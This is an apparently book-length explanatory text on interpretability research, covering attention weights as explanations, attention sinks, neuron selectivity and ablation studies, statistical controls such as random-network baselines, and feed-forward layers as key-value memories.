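*Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) tested whether a network could save computation by learning when to skip its middle painters. The small models trained for the paper could bypass middle layers for easy tokens, but they did no better than ordinary models with fewer layers that used the same amount of computation. Although a trained network can survive the loss of a layer, a model designed to skip layers won't necessarily be more efficient.

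In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) searched for a different sequence of layers for each maths problem. On the easiest problems, Qwen3-8B scored 42.3% with its normal sequence and 92.4% with the best sequences they found. But some of the successes may be luck, because the search could try many sequences and check each against the correct answer, much as Stoney could choose whole numbers after seeing the spectral lines.

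A fairer test is to choose the sequence of layers without knowing the answer. Li and colleagues trained a small network to do this and reported higher accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work and traced the gain to repairs in the format of the model's answers. When the prompt already fixed the format, the small network's first choice for every model was the normal sequence.

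Westerhoff and colleagues also ran blocks of layers twice in Qwen3-8B. Repeating layers 18–22 improved accuracy on a set of exam questions, whereas Sun and colleagues had found no benefit from repeating layers in Llama2-7B. But Westerhoff and colleagues tried every possible block, so the improvement from the best one may partly reflect chance. More clearly, accuracy collapsed when they repeated or skipped a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6. The model's intermediate predictions also changed sharply at that layer, which is further evidence that the early painters do a different job from those in the middle.

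## Attention as looking

The word "attention" also compares a network to a person, but because it is a technical term, people can use it without noticing the analogy. Researchers often display attention weights as a heat map, in which words with higher weights have darker backgrounds. If a model classifies a film review as negative and "waste" has the darkest background, it is natural to conclude that "waste" caused the classification, because what people look at usually affects what they decide.

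If attention is like looking, an input with a high attention weight should strongly influence the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, pointed out that many researchers assumed this without testing it. Some papers state it outright. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), for example, describes the weights as "a direct indication" of what is most important to a model, although it also urges caution about treating them as explanations. The inference isn't fully reliable even for people, who can stare at a page while thinking about something else.

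### Changing the weights without changing the output

Jain and Wallace mainly tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary along. Theirs read each text in both directions and produced a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors, and a classifier used the result:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

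Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight on word $t$, $\theta$ is the classifier's learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability.

They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and how much the output changes when the word is deleted. For film reviews, the rank correlations were only about 0.37 and 0.30, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. In a simpler model that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation with the small-change measure was about 0.65.

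They then kept the word vectors fixed, shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. The change was often small, even when one word had started with a high weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01 in classification tasks, and often found them. In one negative review, the new weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same output.

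Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction. But an LSTM mixes information between words, so the vector at "was" may already contain information about "waste". In that case the classifier could get the same evidence from either position, and it would be a mistake to treat a weight on a position as a weight on the word there.

The results also had exceptions. When a model predicted from hospital records that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention weights often changed the prediction a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records are clear evidence of diabetes, so a model that gives them less weight has little other evidence to use.

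### Removing the items with the most weight

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set selected attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. This test is more modest because it measures the influence of the vectors that enter the attention layer, not of the original words. In models that classify documents by topic or review rating, they compared zeroing the highest weight with zeroing a random one.

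Removing the top item usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights contained some information about influence. But in models that attended to whole sentences, only 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, depending on the dataset, got a different decision when the top sentence was removed and the same decision when a random one was. In 84.2% to 89.6%, neither removal changed the decision. Several sentences in a question about sport may each reveal the topic, so the model can still identify it without any one of them. As with backup heads, an item may have contributed to the decision even if removing it has little effect.

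Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed. They then did the same in an order based on gradients, which measure how much the decision responds to a small change in each weight. If attention weights were the best guide to influence, no other order should regularly change the decision with fewer removals. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without this mixing, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better.

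### The reply to Jain and Wallace

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had given themselves too much freedom by choosing new attention weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The attention layer and the rest of the network adapt to each other during training, and replacing the weights by hand breaks this connection.

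Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the LSTM models and the yes-or-no classification tasks but changed the test in four ways. First, they trained models that had to give every word equal weight. On two sets of news articles, this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect), from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. If a model does almost as well with equal weights, shuffling its learned weights can be expected to have little effect, so they dropped these datasets. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but a heat map for such a model could still mislead a reader into thinking that the darkest words were essential.

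They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary from that alone. The weights varied a great deal for patients without diabetes, so it is less impressive that Jain and Wallace found very different weights for those patients.

In place of separate weights for each text, they trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the original's predictions on all the training texts while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

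$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original. The first term measures the difference between their predictions, the second measures the difference between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts. Such adversaries do exist. On film reviews, one matched the original's accuracy and changed its predictions by only 0.014 on average, although its weights differed by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. But for the same change in predictions, the weights could not differ as much as when Jain and Wallace chose them text by text.

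The remaining test asked whether the original weights contain information that is useful outside the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation, and told it how much weight to give each word. These are its F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentiment of sentences | Sentiment of film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
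| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with the ones it learned itself and, except on anemia, much better than with the adversary's. So the LSTM's weights do pick out words that are relevant to the task. But as with a probe, this doesn't show that the LSTM used those words.

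The two sides also meant different things by "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that shows why the model made its prediction. They reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction in this sense, very different weights should produce a different prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention might be *an* explanation without being the only one. They noted that some researchers require only a plausible explanation, meaning an account of the decision that makes sense to people. On that definition, attention can still explain a prediction even if other weights would produce the same one. Testing plausibility would require asking people to judge the explanations, which neither paper did.

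Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the adversaries should worry anyone who wants a faithful explanation, including interpretability researchers. But they are right that finding another route to the same output doesn't show which route the model took. If a calculator displays 12, the fact that 2 × 6 is 12 is no evidence that it didn't multiply 3 by 4.

### From LSTMs to transformers

These results don't transfer directly to transformers. In the LSTM models, everything that reached the classifier passed through one weighted average. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, each with its own weights at every position, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. Changing one head's weights may therefore have little effect, whether or not those weights track influence. Serrano and Smith warned that networks with several heads might behave differently. They also thought that checking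 whether the decision changed would be too crude a test for language models, which choose among thousands of words and may switch between them easily.

The problem of mixed information still applies. After the first layer, the stream at "was" can contain information that earlier heads copied from "waste", or at least from any word before "was". Attention weights in later layers apply to these mixtures.

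More recently, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a language model that had been told not to use a particular word. In the cases where the model was most likely to fail, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when it failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The share on "Do not" was 0.006 either way. A heat map of these averages over all heads would not show which attempts failed, though the averages could hide a difference in a few important heads.

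### Multiplying the weight by the vector

The picture of looking also leaves out half of the arithmetic. A head doesn't add its attention weights to the residual stream. It adds a weighted sum of vectors:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Here $x_j$ is the input at position $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives it, and $f$ turns the input into the vector that the head copies. The contribution of position $j$ has length $\alpha_{ij}\|f(x_j)\|$. Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2. If the first word's vector has length 0.05 and the second's has length 1, the first contributes 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the second contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The heat map would show the first word four times as strongly, even though the second contributes five times as much.

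Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured these lengths in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. Earlier research had found that many heads put most of their weight on a special marker that separates paragraphs, and that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors tend to be shorter where its weights are higher (rank correlation −0.69), while ordinary words showed almost no relation (−0.06). Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, though their attention weights were not systematically lower.

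They also checked the two measures against human judgements of which German word corresponds to each English one. Using a German-to-English translation model, they guessed the matches from the weights alone and from the weights multiplied by the vectors. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the weights and 25.0% with the products.

A long contribution vector can still have little influence on the output. Another vector pointing in the opposite direction can cancel it, or later layers may not use its direction.

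### Attention sinks

In many language models, most heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks". Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, measured how common sinks are in Meta's Llama 3.1 models, where the first token is a marker for the beginning of the text. The share of heads that gave it an average weight of at least 0.8 was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% in the one with 70 billion and 78% in the one with 405 billion. The analogy with looking would make the marker the most important part of every text, although it is the same every time.

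A better explanation is that softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, so the head can't stop attending the way a person with nothing to look for can close their eyes. It can still add almost nothing to the residual stream by putting those weights on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Suppose the beginning marker always scores 8, an apostrophe in the previous position scores 14 and every other token scores 0. In a text of 100 tokens without an apostrophe, softmax gives the marker about 97% of the weight. If the previous token is an apostrophe, it gets more than 99%. In the real head, the marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest, so the head's output is small unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

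*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks make a sink unavoidable. In the task it studies, a model must output zero at every position except one marked by a trigger, where it must output the average of the tokens so far. Suppose a one-layer model kept 30% of its attention weight on ordinary tokens when it should output zero. Those tokens' vectors would have to be nearly zero, since the proof rules out them always cancelling. But then the model could not output their average at the trigger. To solve the task almost perfectly, it must put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position. For a model with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. If the attention weights don't have to sum to 1, a model can solve the task with no weight on the first token.

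This shows why a head that sometimes needs to do nothing might develop a sink, but not why doing nothing is so often useful. Barbero and colleagues propose that doing nothing prevents over-mixing, in which repeated copying makes different positions too similar. Suppose two positions hold the numbers 0 and 8, and each layer moves the second halfway towards the first. After ten layers the difference is less than 0.01. If the heads put their weight on a sink instead, the difference stays at 8.

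Deeper models and longer texts involve more mixing, so this account predicts more sinks in both. The Llama results fit this prediction, though larger models differ in more than depth. Barbero and colleagues ran a better test by training small models on the same amount of text and varying only the length of the passages. Sinks hardly appeared with passages of 128 tokens and became much more common with longer ones. They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma and found that the change spread further through the network when the beginning marker was missing. That result is harder to interpret, because removing a marker that was always present in training can do general damage. Removing it in one of their small models raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56.

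Neither account explains how a network builds a sink, and there may be no single answer. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that the sink in Llama-2-7B appears around layer 2, where the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer. The first token is also the only one that cannot attend to any other token. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself as well, the share of heads with at least half their weight on the first token fell from 88% to 54%. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traced a circuit for sinks in that model, but each component of the circuit is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks.

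### When a sink does something

Only some sinks let a head do nothing. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. One kind had vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. The other had vectors of ordinary length, so the head added much the same vector to every position that attended to the sink. A heat map can't distinguish the two kinds, but setting the vector to zero changed little for the first and a lot for the second.

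Removing the *attention* to a sink was disruptive for both kinds, even when the sink's vector was close to zero. Suppose a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of zero, and the other 0.1 goes to a token with a vector of length 1. The head's output has length 0.1. If a researcher removes the sink and rescales the remaining weight to 1, the output becomes ten times as long. Serrano and Smith's method would therefore make this sink look very important, although it contributes no information and affects the output by keeping weight away from other tokens.

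If heads use sinks because they have no other way to do nothing, a switch that turns off their output should make those sinks unnecessary. When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with such a switch, sinks with near-zero vectors fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks of the other kind rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

### Attention patterns as a first clue

Attention sinks make heat maps hard to read, and leaving out the first token can make the maps misleading. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.95 and one other word 0.04, rescaling the remaining weights gives that word 80% of the visible total. The head then appears to focus on that word, even though it was doing almost nothing.

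Even with the sink included, an attention pattern records exactly where a head copies from. A weight of zero is more informative than a high one, because it rules out any direct contribution from that position through that head. A regular pattern also suggests a hypothesis that researchers can test by patching. For example, a head that attends from the second "John" in a sentence to the first may detect repeated names.

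The attention pattern doesn't show what the head does with the information it copies. The name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small both attend to "Mary", so two nearly identical heat maps can belong to heads with opposite effects.

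## Artificial neurons as brain cells

Researchers also compare networks to brains, an analogy that has given them methods as well as words. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) recounts that in 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found a cell in a cat's visual cortex that fires strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. Neuroscientists call the stimulus that makes a cell fire most its preferred stimulus, and a graph of its response to a range of stimuli its tuning curve. To learn what a cell or region is for, they damage or silence it and observe what the animal can no longer do.

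*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such methods suit artificial networks, because both fields study systems with millions or billions of parts and a design that favours performance over transparency. Several methods have a direct counterpart:

| In neuroscience | In a network |
|---|---|
| A cell's firing rate | A neuron's activation |
| Its preferred stimulus | The inputs that activate the neuron most |
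| Its tuning curve | The neuron's activation over a controlled range of inputs |
| A lesion | Ablation |
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis, which predicts what a person is seeing or doing from many points in a brain scan | A linear probe |

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the last two methods as essentially equivalent. The analogy between artificial neurons and brain cells suggests that a neuron's preferred stimulus shows what it detects, that a highly selective neuron matters to the network, and that the damage from removing a neuron shows its function.

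### Curve detectors

The first of these inferences worked well in InceptionV1, a network trained to sort photographs into categories. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) reports that some neurons in an early layer respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, although the training data did not label curves. Each of these neurons responds to curves at one orientation, and together they cover almost every orientation.

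For *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying ten of these neurons. When they repeatedly adjusted an image to raise a neuron's activation, they always ended up with curves, even when they rewarded variety. Many of the photographs that activated one neuron most showed clocks, but when they traced the activation back to the previous layer, they found that the curves in the photographs were responsible. A researcher who had looked only at the photographs might have called the neuron a clock detector.

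One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations nearly always went with curves. Weak activations, which are much more common, were harder to interpret. Images of curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output. Some of the rest probably contained faint curves that the labeller missed.

Drawings gave the researchers more control than photographs did. Simple drawn curves raised a neuron's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and changing the curves' colour or brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell while that of the next neuron in the family rose.

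Neuroscientists could run most of these tests on a living cell, but other evidence required access to the weights. Olah and colleagues could see that a curve detector is built from simpler line and curve detectors, and that later neurons for circles and spirals take input from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account of the algorithm. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, which would be unlikely if the account had left out something essential.

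The case is strong because the tests have different weaknesses. Photographs can contain misleading coincidences, such as the clocks, which drawings avoid, though drawings may not resemble what the network normally processes. The curve detectors have limits too. Barely visible changes to a drawing could shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations, and the family had gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later filled gaps with detectors that were not apparent in any single neuron. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which is one sign that networks can spread features across neurons.

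### Selective neurons and important neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the second inference on image classifiers. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is a unit's average activation on the class it responds to most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 8 on ships and 2 on everything else scores 0.6. A score of 1 means the unit responds to only one class.

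They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's error increased. If selective units mattered most, removing them should have increased the error most. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the error less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relation. In a 50-layer network trained on a much larger set of photographs, selective units again mattered no more than others.

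This doesn't count against curve detectors. Curves occur in cups, wheels and faces, so a curve detector would have low class selectivity no matter how important it was. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure selectivity for features such as curves.

Averaging over classes can also hide a unit's importance. If a network has 1,000 equally common classes and removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of them by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured each class separately and found that some units mattered more to particular classes than random directions did. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablating one unit at a time can mislead when other units do the same job, which may explain why studies of selectivity disagreed.

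Those networks are small and old by today's standards, but selectivity is still an unreliable guide in language models. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons that were selective for a phrase's role in a sentence, such as when something happened or who did it. Removing the "time" neurons lowered the score for time phrases by 2.4% to 4.9%, but removing the "agent" neurons from medium-sized models raised the score for agents by 14.4%. The 14.4% figure comes from one training run, though the general pattern held in repeated runs on other models.

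Choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the output works better. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in six models. Removing neurons chosen for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4%, but tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The damaged models made grammatical errors while largely keeping their reasoning abilities. Removing neurons chosen for physical reasoning instead produced well-formed sentences with wrong conclusions. Neuroscientists look for such opposite patterns in patients, because general damage can't easily explain both.

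Importance scores are also more reliable for larger groups of neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons for their importance to reasoning on two separate halves of the data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.059 for single neurons, close to chance, but rose to 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. If a single neuron's importance score changes this much with the data used, a mismatch between that score and the neuron's selectivity is only weak evidence that importance and selectivity are unrelated.

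Narrower behaviours may need far fewer neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of nine neurons, across seven layers, that was both necessary and sufficient for adding the plural "-s" on the prompts used in its follow-up tests. But those prompts were chosen because the group met both conditions on them, so they don't show how often the group is sufficient.

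### A neuron with several apparent meanings

In language models, even finding a neuron's preferred stimulus can go wrong. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most activated one neuron in BERT's final layer. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one of these datasets would have had a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron detects.

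To find out how common this was, the researchers showed two annotators sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some a random selection. The annotators didn't know whether a set was random.

| Sentences shown | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
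| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. More importantly, random directions produced convincing patterns as often as neurons did, a result that *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also stresses. A convincing pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron has a special meaning.

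Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the arrangement of sentences in activation space. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction are likely to be close together. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a town may look alike because they stand on the same street, not because they are in the north, and the ten northernmost in another town may share a different style.

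"Neuron" here means one of the 768 numbers in BERT's output at a marker added to each sentence, not a neuron inside a feed-forward layer. Feed-forward neurons each pass through a nonlinear function separately, which gives more reason to expect each one to have its own meaning, so the illusion might be weaker there. The problem isn't specific to BERT, though. Sharkey and colleagues note that top examples show only correlation. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also attributes the problem to looking only at strong activations. If a neuron responds to all animals but most strongly to dogs, its top ten examples will suggest that it detects only dogs. The study of curve detectors guarded against both problems by examining the full range of activations and drawing images that were not in the dataset.

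### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuroscientists can rarely check their conclusions about a brain against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They simulated its 3,510 transistors and treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as an animal's behaviours.

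In the lesion experiment, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others. A researcher might be tempted to call a transistor the "Donkey Kong transistor" if removing it stops only that game.

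Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". Transistors are switches, and together they form circuits that do simple jobs such as adding binary digits. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that performs some operation while starting up, removing a transistor needed for that operation will stop only Donkey Kong. But it would also stop any fourth game that used the same operation. The experiment correctly shows which of the three games need the transistor, but naming the transistor after the game misdescribes its job. A researcher could make the same mistake by ablating a neuron, seeing that only French translation gets worse, and calling it a French neuron.

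Tuning curves were misleading too. A few transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although they had no direct role in setting it.

The two researchers accept that a chip differs from a brain in many ways. People designed it, it is much smaller, and its parts can't take over from one another as brain regions sometimes do. They also think lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. The study therefore shows only that these methods can give clear, repeatable results that mislead people about how a system works, not that the methods always fail.

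Interpretability researchers can carry over mistakes from the base of an analogy, as the students who misunderstood reservoirs did. Olah and colleagues write that their evidence for curve detectors seems to meet the standards used in neuroscience. If those standards would also accept that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, meeting them is less reassuring, and the evidence from the weights matters more.

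Neuroscientists have also revised the view of neurons that interpretability borrowed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how neuroscientists first explained vision by single selective cells, then by patterns across many cells, and later by how those patterns change over time. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode information about an animal's task after excluding every individually selective cell. Research on image networks also began with selective units and followed much the same path. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and doubt that there is one correct level of description, since biologists study mechanisms at every scale from ion channels to ecosystems.

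Lesions can be hard to interpret even in animals. When researchers suddenly silence a particular region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to the shock that sudden silencing gives to the circuits downstream. Ablating part of a trained network is also a sudden change, because later layers have no chance to adapt, so some of the damage may not reflect what the missing part does.

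### Whether complete access solves the problem

Cammarata and colleagues point out that interpretability has an advantage over neuroscience because researchers can read and change every weight in an artificial network and analyse billions of its activations across a dataset. They argue that an account supported by many different experiments is unlikely to leave out anything big.

Complete access removes some serious obstacles. Neuroscientists can usually record only a small share of an animal's cells, and they can't run the same brain twice from exactly the same state. But Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their chip. They knew every connection, recorded every transistor and could remove any part, and the standard methods still didn't explain how the processor works. Jonas and Kording lacked a good hypothesis. They suggest that somebody who understood binary numbers could have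 looked for a circuit that adds them, and that this guess would have been fairly easy to test. The researchers who studied curve detectors had a specific idea of what the neurons compute, and used their access to check it.

Even with access to a network's internals, researchers must also decide which interventions to try. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) illustrates this with a tiny network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both reproduce the network's output perfectly. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the two circuits are equally simple.

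A different experiment shows that both components are part of the mechanism. If a researcher sets A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit containing only B would output 0, so it must be wrong, and the same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A. This was easy because we knew where the two pathways were. In a large network, some pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

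Neuroscience can help researchers choose experiments. Hu and colleagues describe a study of mice preparing to move. After researchers briefly silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced it in both halves, activity didn't recover before the mice had to respond. Silencing one half at a time would not have revealed that each can restore the other, just as ablating only the name movers in GPT-2 gives a poor idea of what the backup heads contribute.

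### Dead salmons and statistical controls

The salmon in the title comes from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. The analysis found activity related to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 points each have a 5% chance of passing a test by accident, about 50 will pass.

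Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT with random weights. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations but not the probe's accuracy, because even random weights usually give "awful" and "superb" different activations, so the probe can learn which words appear in negative reviews.

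They therefore propose comparing a trained network with random ones, using the same analysis. With $B$ random networks, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

where $k$ is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. If 3 out of 100 do, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. They tried this on three properties:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with 100 random networks |
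|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer does better | No layer is clearly better |
| A word's part of speech | BERT | Layers do better | Only the middle layers are clearly better |
| The latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Even the starting vectors do much better | The final layers are clearly better |

For places, the random networks kept the trained starting vectors, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The comparison therefore measures what the later layers add. A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but the probe gives no good evidence that the network learned to compute it there.

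Other recent work uses similar controls for interventions. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compares removing chosen neurons with removing random ones, and cites the same practice in lesion studies. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares each ablation with 500 random ones at the same layer and corrects for the number of tests. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tests features found by a sparse autoencoder by shuffling the labels on its texts 200 times. The largest difference in activation between two kinds of text was 31.55 with the real labels and averaged 1.43 with shuffled ones.

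These controls can show that an effect is too large to be an accident, but not what the component does. The steering paper warns that a label based on a feature's top examples may describe when the feature is active, not what it causes. The Donkey Kong transistor would also pass a comparison with random transistors, because removing most other transistors stops either every game or none.

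## Feed-forward layers as stores of facts

Given the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", a language model such as GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". It learned this in training, so its weights must contain the information in some form. A researcher who thinks of the network as a filing cabinet or a database will want to know where the fact is stored. The feed-forward layers are an obvious candidate because they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. If the residual stream has $d$ numbers, the attention heads in a block have about $4d^2$ weights and the feed-forward layer usually has $8d^2$.

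### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treated each neuron in a feed-forward layer as a memory with a key and a value. Leaving out the biases, the layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $m$ is the number of neurons and $f$ is the nonlinear function. The key $k_i$ contains the neuron's weights in the first matrix, and the value $v_i$ contains its weights in the second. The dot product measures how well the input matches the key, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to these matches. If three neurons have matches of 2, −1 and 0.5, and $f$ sets negative numbers to zero, the output is $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$. The neuron that responds to "Nobel" and "Peace" together is a memory of this kind. Its key matches the two words, and its value raises the score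 of "Prize".

An attention head computes its keys and values from the text, whereas a feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed weights. The feed-forward layer also has no softmax, so it can retrieve hundreds of memories at once, or none.

The formula only restates the layer's arithmetic. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer pointed out this reading in 2017. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which studies an architecture without attention heads, notes that any linear transformation can count as a memory that maps keys to values. A layer with random weights would fit the formula as well as a trained one, so the analogy needs evidence about what the keys match and what the values do.

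Geva and colleagues looked for this evidence in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it best. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25, and found one or more for every key. A key in layer 1 matched text ending in "substitutes", and a key in layer 16 matched text about television shows. Keys in lower layers mostly matched particular words, while keys in upper layers more often matched topics. A weakness of this evidence is that Geva and colleagues did not compare their keys with random directions, which also produced convincing patterns in BERT.

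To find which words a value promotes, they multiplied it by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with the residual stream. They then checked whether the word the value promoted most was also the next word in the text that best matched its key. In layers 1–10 it almost never was. In the upper layers the two words agreed up to 3.5% of the time, which is rare but thousands of times more often than chance. Agreement was much stronger for a few memories. One value in layer 15 promoted "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that best matched its key.

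A database lookup usually returns one record, but in this model a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single memory. For example, one memory might add 3 to the score of "Paris" and 2 to "London", while another adds 3 to "Rome" and 2 to "London". "London" then has the highest total, 4, although neither memory scores it highest. These results support the idea that neurons detect patterns and promote words, but they do not show that a neuron contains a fact.

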